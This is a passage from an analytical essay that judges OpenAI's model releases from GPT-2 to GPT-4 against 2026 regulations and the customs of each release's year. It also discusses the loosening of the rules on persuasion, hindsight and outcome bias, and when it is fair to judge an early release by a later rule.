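Taken literally, the new laws would mostly not have applied to the early models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the law would have covered neither. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which would include GPT-4 but not GPT-3. A more useful test is whether OpenAI did the kinds of things these rules now require.

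| Expected in 2026 | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-3 API, 2020 | ChatGPT, 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | None | None | Secret ones existed, but it is unclear whether they applied | Secret |
| Tests before release | Few before February, more before the later stages | Yes, including whether readers could spot its news articles | Some, without published results | Yes, over about seven months |
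| Outside evaluation | Four partners, after the first stage | One known study, of extremist text | None known | More than 50 experts |
| Named decision-maker | None | None | None, and the outside directors were not told | A joint board with unnamed members |
| Published report on risks | In August, six months after the announcement | Part of the research paper | None | System card, five weeks after Bing began using the model |
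| Incident reporting | General findings from monitoring | A summary after 21 months | None | None |

None of these releases would satisfy the 2026 rules. GPT-4 comes closest. ChatGPT does worse than GPT-2 on outside evaluation and published reports, although OpenAI released it more than three years later. Judging each release by the customs of its own year leads to different conclusions.

| Release | Custom of its year | How OpenAI compared |
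|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Researchers published papers and often code, and companies kept some models back without citing misuse | More careful |
| GPT-3 API | Large companies described their biggest language models but kept them in-house | More willing to give outsiders access, but with unusually detailed controls |
| ChatGPT | Companies selling language models had just agreed to publish rules, test for harm and document weaknesses; Google and Anthropic were holding back chatbots | Less careful |
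| GPT-4 | Rivals were hurrying out chatbots after ChatGPT's success | More thorough in testing and in publishing the results |

GPT-2's release fails most of the 2026 expectations because hardly anyone followed those practices in 2019. ChatGPT's failures are harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew how to do better. It had published a document on the risks of DALL·E 2 in April 2022, and by the autumn it was recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. OpenAI could fairly reply that ChatGPT did little that developers could not already do through the API, but ChatGPT was free and much easier to use.

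### How the rules on propaganda loosened

OpenAI's rules on propaganda, the danger that worried it most in 2019, became stricter and then looser, so the rules in these tables did not become steadily stricter.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion among four kinds of risk the company would measure before releasing a model. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess models before release for their potential to manipulate people, swing elections or produce highly effective propaganda. It would instead rely on its rules against using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations.

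OpenAI said the framework now covered only "severe harm", which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk also had to be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. Propaganda is probably not a new risk, because a government can already hire writers, or an immediate one, because opinions usually change slowly.

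GPT-2 would have passed even OpenAI's stricter framework of 2023, which allowed the company to release models it rated as medium risk or lower. A medium rating for persuasion meant that a model was about as persuasive as ordinary human writing, and GPT-2 was no more persuasive than that.

Oren Etzioni, the founder of a group that fights manipulated media, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable because manipulation is hard to measure before release. The experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly support this second view, since none of them could show whether a propagandist would find an audience.

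OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for a model on its own servers, but the company cannot monitor people who have downloaded a model's weights. In August 2025, it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how much harm someone could do by fine-tuning the larger one, and they described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the model to be as good as possible at hacking challenges and, with access to a web browser, at biological tasks related to making weapons. Even after this training, it did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already released and had not rated High in either area.

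OpenAI had tested what other people might turn a finished model into, which is much better than testing only the version it intended to publish. The Middlebury Institute had done something similar in 2019, when it fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing. But the 2025 training covered biology and hacking, not the propaganda that Middlebury had studied. OpenAI had therefore become more careful about catastrophic misuse of open weights but less careful about the kind of misuse it had feared from GPT-2.

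Manipulation has since returned to the rules in a weaker form. Google DeepMind (2025) added it to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. In May 2026 OpenAI included it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with the laws in California and Europe. The document lists influence operations and election interference among the risks, but OpenAI describes its approach to them as "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release. Google also calls its threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach it, partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. Hugh Zhang had made a similar argument for publishing GPT-2 in 2019.

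A critic who judges GPT-2 by "the 2026 standard" therefore has to specify which 2026 standard they mean. Under OpenAI's current framework, the company could have published the full model on the first day.

### The argument that no harm followed

The most common objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 is that nothing bad happened when it finally released the full model. Set out in steps, the argument is:

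1. OpenAI published the full GPT-2, and no serious harm followed.
2. If no serious harm followed in November 2019, none would have followed in February.
3. A precaution against harm that would not have happened is needless.
4. OpenAI's caution was therefore needless.

The claim that no harm followed may be wrong, because the people looking for misuse could have missed it. But anyone has been able to download the full model for seven years, and a disaster large enough to justify alarm would probably have left some trace in that time. A moderate amount of spam might not have. It is therefore reasonable to accept the claim for serious harms, but it remains unsettled for small ones.

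There is a different objection to inferring from the quiet release in November that a February release would have been harmless too. People may have used the nine months to prepare, in which case the delay helped bring about the quiet release that critics now cite against it. Many successful precautions look unnecessary afterwards for this reason. For GPT-2, though, there is little sign that the delay made the difference. OpenAI had improved its detector by November, but the detector would not have worked well on social media, and most people had never heard of GPT-2. The full model would probably have caused little harm in February as well.

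The same objection is much stronger for GPT-3. OpenAI stopped hundreds of people from misusing it, and nobody knows what they would have done with the weights. What people did with GPT-J, such as flooding a forum with offensive posts, was not catastrophic, but it suggests that OpenAI's controls on GPT-3 prevented at least some abuse.

A precaution can be justified even if the harm would not have happened, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down. The claim that such a precaution is needless is therefore the weakest step in the argument. Whether a precaution is justified depends on how likely the harm seemed beforehand, how bad it would have been and how large the precaution's drawbacks were. A delay is worthwhile when *p* × *L* × *r* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of harm, *L* is the size of the loss, *r* is the share of the loss that the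 delay would prevent and *C* is the size of the delay's drawbacks.

As an example with invented figures, suppose an immediate release has a 10% chance of causing $20 million of fraud, and a delay would prevent a quarter of it. On average, the delay would prevent $500,000 of fraud. If it costs researchers $300,000 in lost work, the laboratory should wait. But in nine cases out of ten there would have been no fraud to prevent, and critics could point out that the delay had achieved nothing.

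A critic can object that this reasoning justifies almost any precaution if the laboratory imagines a large enough loss. This is a good objection, particularly to OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, which gave no estimates of these quantities. The formula helps only if the laboratory has some evidence for its figures and changes them when it learns more. OpenAI had weak evidence in February, but it looked for more and released larger models as its estimate of the risk fell.

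The uneventful release of GPT-2 is a good reason to worry less about another model of similar ability, but not about models in general, since a few releases could easily avoid serious harm by luck. If each of four releases had an independent one-in-five chance of causing serious harm, there would still be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that none of them did. Later models were also far more capable, so the experience with GPT-2 became less relevant with each one. A rule that laboratories should keep releasing models until somebody proves serious harm is close to the burden of proof that Miles Brundage, in 2025, accused OpenAI of setting up.

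### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

The argument from absence of harm is persuasive partly because people are bad at setting aside their knowledge of how things turned out. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of the war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, listed four possible outcomes, and asked how likely each had been, given the facts in the account.

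People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average chance of 34%. Fischhoff told another group that the British had won, and they gave it 57%. He told a third group that the Gurkhas had won, and they gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% in the group that was told no result. All of them had read the same account, so the supposed result made the evidence for it seem stronger. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and their answers still leaned towards it.

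Unlike hindsight bias, which affects how probable an outcome seems, outcome bias affects how good a decision seems, and it can occur even when everyone knows the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to judge decisions such as a doctor's choice to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. Students rated the decision lower when they read that the man had died than when they read that he had survived, although the risk was the same in both versions and the doctor could not have known whether he would survive. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but outcomes affected them anyway.

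When nothing goes wrong, these biases make a precaution look wasteful and a risk look wise. People who know that GPT-2 did little harm are likely to overestimate how obvious this was in February 2019, and so to judge OpenAI too harshly for waiting. They are also likely to judge it too leniently over ChatGPT, because no disaster followed in the week it launched. Stable Diffusion's release looks worse in hindsight because offenders used the model to make images of child abuse. The stronger criticism of Stability AI is that it released the model after Google had publicly warned about similar training data.

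Fischhoff's further experiment suggests that trying to forget the outcome will not help much. Documents written before the outcome was known are safer to rely on, because hindsight could not have influenced them. For example, OpenAI said in its announcement of GPT-2 that it was not sure it had made the right decision.

### Why custom is not a complete defence

Judging a laboratory only by the habits of its time avoids hindsight, but it can excuse carelessness that was common then. An American court faced this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had lost coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. Most tugs did not carry radios for this purpose, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable because radios were cheap and reliable. He wrote that a whole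 industry could be too slow to adopt useful new devices.

His reasoning applies more strongly to AI laboratories than to tugboat owners. In 2022 only a handful of companies could build the most capable models, so each did much to create the custom it might later offer as an excuse. Custom also lagged behind what researchers thought was right. Most researchers surveyed in 2019 agreed that institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it, but few institutions did so.

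### When a later rule is a fair test

It is fair to judge an early release by a later rule if the laboratory already knew about the risk, could have taken the precaution at the time, and could have borne the burden. A laboratory cannot guard against a danger nobody has thought of, or hire evaluators when there are none. It should also not have to take a precaution whose burden outweighs the likely harm.

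Judging GPT-2 by biological thresholds is unfair. It often failed to write a sensible news story, so there was no reason to measure how well it could help someone build a biological weapon. It is also unfair to judge any release before 2023 by whether the lab reported incidents to a government, because no public office existed to receive reports on AI models. But OpenAI could have published its own figures on the misuse of GPT-3, since it had the records.

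It is fair to judge the release of GPT-2 by whether OpenAI set written conditions for it. OpenAI had identified the risk, and it could have written down in a few hours how much misuse would make it stop, or when it would publish the next model if it found none. It deserves some criticism for not doing so.

It is fair to judge nearly all these releases by how well their makers did hostile testing, or red-teaming. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended it in 2018, two years after Twitter users exposed how badly the chatbot Tay had been tested. A few dozen testers cost very little compared with training a large model. OpenAI met this standard fairly well with GPT-4 but less well with GPT-3 in AI Dungeon.

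It is fair to judge Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 by whether the company first tested the effects of malicious fine-tuning. Researchers had known for years that fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and it was cheap enough that Meta could easily have paid for many experiments before sending out the weights. The results might not have changed its decision, but Meta would have known more about the model it was releasing.

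ChatGPT fails the test most clearly on documentation. OpenAI had seen people misuse GPT-3 and had already written a public document on DALL·E 2's risks. Writing a similar one for ChatGPT would have taken some staff time and perhaps delayed the launch by a few weeks. OpenAI had no deadline and expected little from ChatGPT, so it had little to lose by waiting.
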